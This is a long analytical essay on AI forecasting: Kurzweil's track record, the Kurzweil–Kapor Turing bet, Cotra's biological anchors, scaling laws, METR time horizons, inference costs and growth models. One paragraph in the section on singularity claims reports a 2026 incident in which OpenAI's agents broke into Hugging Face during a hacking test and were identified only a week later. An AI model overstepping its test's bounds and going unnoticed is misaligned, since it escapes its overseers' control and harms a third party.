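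In his IEEE Spectrum article, John Rennie examined some of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Kurzweil correctly predicted that portable computers would be lighter and thinner and come in many shapes and sizes. He also predicted that they would commonly be embedded in clothing, rings and earrings, and that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil defended the prediction about clothing and jewellery by citing music players worn as pins and health monitors woven into underwear. Even counting bank cards with chips as computers, Rennie doubted that many people carried a dozen, let alone a dozen linked in a network.

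Kurzweil had also written that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. He defended this by saying that most chips of two kinds, one of them image sensors, already had stacked layers. But he also cited a forecast that chips stacked with the leading new technique would make up 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. In 2005 he told a conference that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothes and surroundings. Rennie replied that if this only meant that phones and tablets would do a computer's work, some of the audience already had such devices in their pockets.

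The scores also depend on how a judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long journeys, while local roads would still be conventional. This appears as two predictions in Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but as a single prediction it would have been false.

Kurzweil fairly complained that his critics tended to pick out a handful of failures and ignore the rest. Armstrong's lists avoid that problem, but Luu objected to how Armstrong added up the results, because the percentages are shares of all ratings rather than of predictions. When Luu averaged the ratings for each of the 105 statements about 2019, only 3 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". However, averaging pulls disputed statements towards the middle of the scale, so fewer count as "true" or "false". Since most of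 the 34 volunteers rated the whole list, 12 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the share of statements that a typical volunteer rated "true".

None of these scores measures how hard the predictions were. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore triviality, so a forecast that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. Luu noticed that most of the predictions he rated correct were safe, such as that the economy would not collapse. Even Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 forecast of an online society had a precedent in France, where by 1987 people were using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. But Armstrong thought that many of the predictions were specific enough for a 30 per cent success rate to be far better than chance. That seems right, but nobody has worked out the success rate expected by chance, and many of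 the predictions would be right or wrong together because they depend on the same trend.

### Devices and what people did with them

Kurzweil predicted new devices based on cheaper computing, then predicted how those devices would change people's lives. The overall scores combine both kinds of prediction, so they don't show how often each kind was right, but some predictions about devices can be paired with predictions about their effects.

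| The technology | What people would do with it |
|---|---|
| Thin, light portable computers by 2009: right | Pupils learn from software while teachers attend to motivation and well-being, by 2009: wrong |
| Displays that project images into the eye, by 2009: a few products existed | Phone calls routinely use them for three-dimensional images, by 2019: wrong |
| Speech translation on phones by 2009: the first apps appeared that year | People commonly use it for calls between languages, by 2009: wrong |
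| Genetic data becomes much cheaper every year: right | Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year, by 2011: wrong |

In each pair, the forecast about the device was more accurate than the forecast about its use. But these cases are hand-picked, and there are exceptions in both directions. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to become a common material for computing circuits by 2019, and they didn't. The two forecasts for 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate were that there would still be a human underclass and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. Both are about society, and neither depends much on the price of computing. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 pointed out that several software forecasts, including live captions and everyday machine translation, had come true only in the previous few years, and that nobody would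 have predicted these successes from the methods of 1999.

Kurzweil's prediction about life expectancy shows how an exponential forecast can go wrong outside computing. He wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year. Luu put the actual gain at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the turning point around 2029, eighteen years later than he had predicted in 2001.

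### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's best-known prediction for 2029, that a computer will pass the Turing test, is the subject of a formal bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet him that no computer would pass by then, with $20,000 at stake for charity. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out general rules and left the details to a committee. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours, according to the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least level with two of the three people when the judges order the candidates by how human they seem.

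In 2014 organisers in London announced that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed a Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the program, found it lacking and did not claim to have won his bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

Better evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time. They would have picked it 50 per cent of the time if they couldn't tell the difference, so they found the machine more convincing than the human. Without that instruction,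 they picked it only 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that many participants were poor interrogators.

That result would have astonished most people in 2002, but two hours with a prepared judge is a much harder test than five minutes. A judge with that much time can teach the candidate a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or check whether its life story is consistent. Even so, Kurzweil has a good chance of winning. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community estimate for *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor* (2020) was 85 per cent in September 2025.

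He expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain, but if he does win, that won't be the reason. Passing the test may also matter less than he thought. Another forecast on the same Metaculus page gave AI a 12 per cent chance of making $1 million on a retail website from a $100,000 investment before 2030. Forecasters evidently thought a machine could pass for a person well before it could run a shop that profitably.

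### Dates within a lifetime

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates that would let them live to see the event. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates fell around the year each colleague would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

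Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the idea on a larger collection of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* and did not confirm it. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions of human-level AI. Of those, 12 predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 18 per cent would have fallen in that range. They tested the strict version of the idea, in which the date coincides with the end of the forecaster's life, and Kelly's claim was looser. Whether Kurzweil fits depends on the prediction, since he was born in 1948 and would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Even when a date is convenient for the forecaster, that isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong.

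Armstrong and Sotala found some evidence that forecasters instead tend to put AI about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 gave a date between 16 and 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also criticised forecasters who predicted a date by comparing computers with brains, without showing that AI needs no new insights.

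### Cotra's biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to fill in the missing steps is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Like Kurzweil she began with the brain, but she asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and treated the answer as very uncertain. She spread her probability over several biological comparisons, or anchors:

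| Anchor for the training computation | Weight |
|---|---|
| What a human brain performs between birth and adulthood | 5 per cent |
| What it takes to train a network about as powerful as a brain, with three versions for short, medium and long tasks | 65 per cent |
| The same, but for a network with about as many adjustable settings as the genome has bytes | 10 per cent |
| What all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution | 10 per cent |
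| More than any of these | 10 per cent |

The lifetime anchor starts at about 10²⁴ operations and the evolution anchor at about 10⁴¹, a range of seventeen powers of ten. Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford each amount. In simplified form, training becomes affordable in the first year t when

S(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Here R is the number of operations needed with the algorithms of 2020, S is the money spent on the largest training run, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the requirement since 2020. She assumed that spending would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of American economic output. She also assumed that operations per dollar would double every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years.

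Cotra's model gave a median date of about 2050. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, summarised it as giving more than a 10 per cent chance by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2055 and about 80 per cent by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. The next year she gave 2036 as her median for a related milestone, AI that could do almost every job people do remotely.

Cotra's dates moved earlier, whereas Moravec's moved later. Her forecast has so far been too cautious about inputs, which helps to explain the difference. Multiplied together, her assumptions for the years after 2025 make the left side of the formula grow about 2.5 times a year. Over the past decade the comparable figure was closer to ten, and spending has not slowed to the pace she assumed. Crossing the whole range of seventeen powers of ten would take 43 years at 2.5 times a year and 17 years at ten times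 a year. The faster rate can't be relied on to last 17 years, because the size of the economy would soon limit spending.

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will need only 20 watts to think. He also argued that new algorithms can change the requirement by an unknown amount, and that Moravec had used much the same method decades earlier. Yudkowsky still suspected that AI would arrive well before 2050.

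Karnofsky answered that the anchors were meant only to put rough bounds on the date. That is a fair defence of the wide range, but the median depends on the weights within that range, which came largely from judgement. GPT-4's training used about twenty times the computation of the unadjusted lifetime anchor, but it did not cause anything like an industrial revolution. Cotra had anticipated this by raising that anchor to allow for less efficient learning. But the size of such an adjustment depends on the algorithms, as Yudkowsky argued.

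Luu criticised the model's assumptions about the price of computing. He argued that its probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34 per cent if chips stop improving after 2025 to 88 per cent if computing becomes free, and that Cotra had no expert basis for choosing a value in between. Her short-run assumption has been close so far, with operations per dollar growing slightly faster than she expected. Her long-run assumption, that hardware can still improve about a millionfold, remains untested.

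### The claims that it has already begun

In January 2026 Elon Musk said that the singularity had already started, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same on a podcast later that year. Altman had written in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that neither man had defined the term "singularity", and went through the usual definitions one at a time.

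Kurzweil's merger of people with machines hasn't happened. Another definition of the singularity is growth in technology that has escaped human control. Marcus argued that people can still switch the machines off. He dismissed as a counterexample the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. He wrote that a person had started the test with the usual safeguards turned off, and that a physical firewall would have stopped the attack. All of that may be true, but being able to switch machines off is of limited use when nobody knows they need to, and OpenAI's own account from August says that it identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

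Marcus was more convincing about I. J. Good's definition, a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task. He tested AI against ten achievements from a bet he had made about eighteen months earlier with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. By his count, AI could manage at most two. Marcus is a party to the bet, which runs until the end of 2027, so his count deserves the same caution as Kurzweil's scoring of his own predictions. Marcus expects superintelligence at some point, though probably not this decade, and he doubts that people will look back on any single moment as the singularity.

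## Measurements of what more computation buys in capability

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all had to guess how much ability a given amount of computation would produce. AI developers now measure part of this relationship. They train a series of models with increasing amounts of computation, record each model's error and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the error of their language models closely followed a simple formula:

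L = aC^(−0.05)

Here C is the computation used in training, a is a constant, and L is the model's average error in predicting the next word or word fragment of a text.

Ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 per cent. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing roughly fourfold a year, and at that pace a millionfold increase takes ten years.

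Later versions of the formula add a constant to the error because text is too unpredictable for any model to guess every word. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

### Why small falls in error matter

An 11 per cent improvement in L from ten times the computation can accompany a large gain in capability, because L is an average over every word, and most words are poor tests of what a model can do. Suppose that one word in a thousand is the answer to a multiplication problem, and that the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The error for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so the error on those answers falls from 4.6 to 0.1. If the average error was 2, it falls by only about 0.2 per cent, even though the model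 has learned to multiply.

Small errors also add up over long tasks. If a task has n steps, and a model fails each step with probability e and can't recover, it completes the task with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Over a hundred steps, a 5 per cent failure rate per step gives a 0.6 per cent chance of completing the task, a 1 per cent rate gives 37 per cent, and a 0.1 per cent rate gives 90 per cent. The research nonprofit METR has tested AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with software tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

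A scaling law predicts a model's average error fairly well, but not which jobs the model will be able to do. Researchers have to test the model on those jobs to find out.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

The relationship between computation and results long predates language models. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The chess data run from a 1957 program that played like a novice to the superhuman programs of 2019. Elo points measure skill in chess and Go and are calculated from game results.

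| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88 per cent | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49 per cent | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73 to 94 per cent | 18 to 22 for each forecast length |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy | 87 per cent | 5 |
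| Offshore oil exploration by BP | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85 per cent | 33 |

In every field, steady gains required exponentially more computing power, as Quiggin suspected in 2005. The American weather service increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017, while the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Doubling the resolution of a weather model takes eight times the computation, because the model divides the atmosphere in three dimensions.

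Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for 49 to 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields, but those percentages are R² values, which can't show that more computing power caused the gains. The researchers reply that engineers have tested the causal link directly. The weather service, for instance, runs a forecast for longer than its schedule allows to see whether a faster computer would help. Such tests show that computing power matters, but not how much of the improvement it caused, since programmers were improving the algorithms over the same decades. They also cite a study which found that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. That finding is hard to reconcile with attributing only 12 per cent of the improvement in chess to everything except computing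 power.

The oil result is the weakest because Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped three for sparse or implausible data, leaving only BP. They found that with a fixed amount of computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. BP's computing power grew by about 70 per cent a year, which is worth about 10 points, so on these figures it offset most of the decline.

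Whether these returns look small depends on the unit. A lead of 242 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by four, if draws count as half a win. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds a steady number of Elo points and multiplies the odds by four, so the same data can support a claim of either diminishing returns or exponential progress.

### The record since 2023

The broadest measure of current AI models' capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) into one score. Combining them helps because a single benchmark can't distinguish between models that all do very well or very badly on it. METR instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

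| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | about 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5 per cent (July 2025) | 98 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5 per cent (March 2026) | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

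The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The best models went from near zero to near perfect in fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4 and in six months on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, as saying that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

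Epoch found errors in many of the problems and corrected the set in June 2026, so the two FrontierMath scores come from slightly different tests. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's software features for managing the model's memory of the game, and 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models from different companies, and it is still more than a hundred times the best score six months earlier.

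### How far to trust a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50 per cent. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the expert's working time, not the model's. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do half of all two-hour jobs, because the tasks come mostly from software work with answers that a computer can check.

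METR's original analysis found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and its more recent data suggests a doubling time closer to four months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

The choice of tasks affects the estimates considerably. When METR added longer tasks and revised its suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper even though the models had not changed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite because it has too few tasks long enough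 to test the best models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times behind METR's time horizons. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and nobody finished others. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, however, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This is the one bias the post could not test, and it would affect the slope.

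Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, using the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked, but this doesn't apply to the growth since models passed the half-hour mark.

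Time horizons also show that the scaling law is a poor guide to performance on tasks. Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI trends, found that AI agents behave roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as *Agent economics* explains. On this pattern, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 per cent of four-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon then means halving the failure rate. If the failure rate fell only as fast as the error in the scaling law, each doubling would take a million times the training computation. But horizons doubled about three times a year while training computation grew fourfold a year. Either agents improved in ways that the average error on text doesn't measure, or the improvement came from something other than training computation.

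### Spending as a measure of capability

Judging models by their training computation can overestimate some and underestimate others. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, yet smaller models that reasoned step by step beat it at mathematics and programming. GPT-5 followed in August and did better on most tests, although Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train it than GPT-4.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch's comparison covers only the training of the finished models, not the experiments behind them.

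Gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, explain much of the difference. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of about threefold a year for image recognition since 2012 and sixfold a year for recent models across many benchmarks. Other estimates run as high as sixtyfold a year, but the higher estimates are less certain because they cover shorter periods. Over five years, threefold annual gains reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 240, and sixtyfold gains by a factor of nearly 800 million. This range is too wide to determine precisely how much of the recent progress came from computation.

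Operations per second is also an incomplete measure of hardware capacity, because running an AI agent depends heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

METR's study of Anthropic gives another reason not to infer capability from computation. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

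Developers also use computation after training, each time a model answers a question, which is called inference. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and a longer chain usually gives a better result. Unlike the cost of training, the total cost of inference grows with every question the model answers.

### Ord on the cost of recent gains

Ord argues that this shift makes recent progress much less sustainable than it looks. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics contest for school pupils. A hundred times more inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, about half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from a hundred times more inference would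 take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since roughly 10,000 times more training raised the score on a similar contest from 26 to 88 per cent.

These gains were cheap at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. If it adds 1 per cent to the cost of training, increasing it tenfold adds only another 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought companies were close to that point in October 2025. He estimated that a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more reinforcement learning, which is not feasible. That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to use more computation, which he regards as giving a model more time rather than making it more intelligent.

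In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate the hourly cost of AI agents, dividing the cost of a task at a given horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest and $13 near its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon. It failed half of those tasks, so an hour's worth of finished work cost about $700.

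If every increase in the horizon also raises the hourly cost, the capabilities on METR's chart become possible some time before anyone would pay to use them. Ord calls his evidence moderate. He had few models to compare, did not plot cost against release date, and suspected that the prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

### Epoch's reply, and the price of a task

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the high costs last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability generally falls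 five- to tenfold a year. At the top of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Epoch also thinks Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on too little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts. In a separate study, one reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as steeply as another, but the study used far less computation than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can change.

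Studies disagree about how fast AI prices are falling. According to Genewein and colleagues, one study found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, and another found a factor of thirteen. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or by a factor of at least 3.3 a year, and that the rate varied between tasks. The price per token is also a poor substitute for the price of a task, because if tokens become ten times cheaper and a model uses ten times as many, the customer's bill stays the same.

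The cost of the best available performance, however, has risen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices for a fixed level of performance fell very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required costlier models. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects shortages of computing capacity to push up the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Ord and Epoch can both be right, because Ord describes the cost of a new ability when it first appears and Epoch describes how that cost changes afterwards.

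Together, the two trends suggest that affordable AI will lag behind METR's chart. If prices fall fivefold each year, o3's $350 an hour would reach the human rate of $120 in about eight months. If the gap at launch stays about that size, the lag is less than a year, which hardly matters to a forecast about the 2040s. If the gap keeps growing, the lag grows only with its logarithm, so a hundredfold gap would take about three years to close at the same rate. Epoch admits that the fall in prices may slow, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in general use.

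Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that bills also rise because models now do larger tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long should use more computation, and that alone doesn't make AI worse value than a person. Ord's hourly rate already adjusts for task length. A commenter in *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questioned the hourly rate, arguing that completing a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much.

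Evidence from 2026 counts against Ord's stronger suggestion that developers may no longer be able to turn more computation into more intelligence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out any reasoning, so long chains of reasoning could not improve its results. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon without written reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, Astra's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the test was almost too easy for Astra, but even the bottom of the researchers' wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 7 minutes predicted for 2028. OpenAI also reports that in its simulations Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its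 earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes.

### Are the returns diminishing?

The critics are right about diminishing returns in the sense that each further step in performance takes a multiple of the previous computation. The scaling law, the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied and OpenAI's charts all show this. Genewein and colleagues say that progress would be slow if new abilities grew only linearly while computation grew exponentially, but that abilities would also grow exponentially if they rose in proportion to computation. They leave open which is happening.

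The data may never settle whether more computation brings diminishing returns, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. One more point on a benchmark may be a trivial improvement or a very large one. In the o1 chart, the score rises from 20 to 80 per cent with a hundred times more inference. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase, which looks like diminishing returns. Expressed as odds, the same gain is from 1:4 to 4:1, or fourfold for each tenfold increase, which is the same rate as in chess.

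Forecasters' track records are a better test, and so far those who expected slower progress have mostly been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Researchers who tested Astra without written reasoning also predicted too little progress, and their error was apparent within months. These errors matter because the forecasters already knew from scaling laws that returns to computation diminish. They still expected too little, presumably because they underestimated how fast the inputs and the algorithms would improve.

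The forecasts were about benchmarks, though, and covered years when computation was growing fast. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, and Ord expects noticeable slowing from 2027. Epoch's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but it is too early to test either prediction.

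By a rough calculation, progress in AI would slow but not stop if the spending boom ended. If training computation grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective computation grows twelvefold. If spending then stopped growing while hardware kept improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, effective computation would grow 4.5-fold a year, about 60 per cent of the former pace when counted in doublings. If efficiency instead improves sixtyfold a year, the pace would fall only to about 80 per cent. Both percentages are probably too high, because researchers need computation to find better algorithms.

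### Reliability and open-ended work

A 50 per cent success rate is useful when someone can easily check the result and try again, but not for running a payroll or writing a prescription. METR also reports horizons at 80 per cent success. Claude Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50 per cent. If the chance of failure per minute is constant, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent has a horizon of about 14 minutes at 99 per cent. The data barely constrain the 99 per cent horizon, and estimates of it can differ by a factor of twenty depending on the curve used.

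Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that took people about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

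Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It times skilled people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well may finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. But treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work makes a forecast far too optimistic. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the chart often imply that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

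Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need answers that a computer can check quickly, and this shared bias helps explain the rest of the gap. As a result, models are trained most on the work that is easiest to test. Choosing a research direction has no such answer, and its success may take years to judge.

METR tried to measure work of this kind in November 2026 by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. It also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.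 METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, but its staff considered none of the tests useful.

Epoch ran a similar trial the same month, giving six models tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

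## Economic growth models and national accounts

The third link in the forecast is the effect of machines' capabilities on economic output. Economists test it with national accounts, the official statistics on a country's output, income and investment. They focus mainly on growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by the use of more labour and capital.

Nordhaus collected computer prices to find out whether cheap computation could make the whole economy grow explosively. He concluded that it need not affect total growth at all, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People also need physical goods such as food, and making almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as computation. If those inputs stay scarce, they limit output however cheap computation becomes.

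### How easily computation replaces labour

How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio between two inputs when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. If computation becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour and firms use 2 per cent more of it per worker, the elasticity is 2. This differs from Quiggin's elasticity of demand, which compares purchases of computation only with its own price.

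Take an economy with two equally weighted inputs, computation C and labour L. Writing σ for the elasticity of substitution, a standard formula for output is

Y = (½Cʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = √(CL). The table shows how many times larger output gets when computation grows and labour stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Computation × 1,000 | Computation × 1,000,000 | Computation × 1,000, with a weight of 3 per cent |
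|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | 3.7 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computation and labor is 0.5, output at most doubles, because labor limits production. If it is 2, machines do a growing share of the work, and output eventually grows almost as fast as computation.

Equal weights give computation more than its share of income. Computers account for about 3 per cent of American business income, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). The last column uses that weight, and the gains are much smaller.

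### Nordhaus's growth explosion

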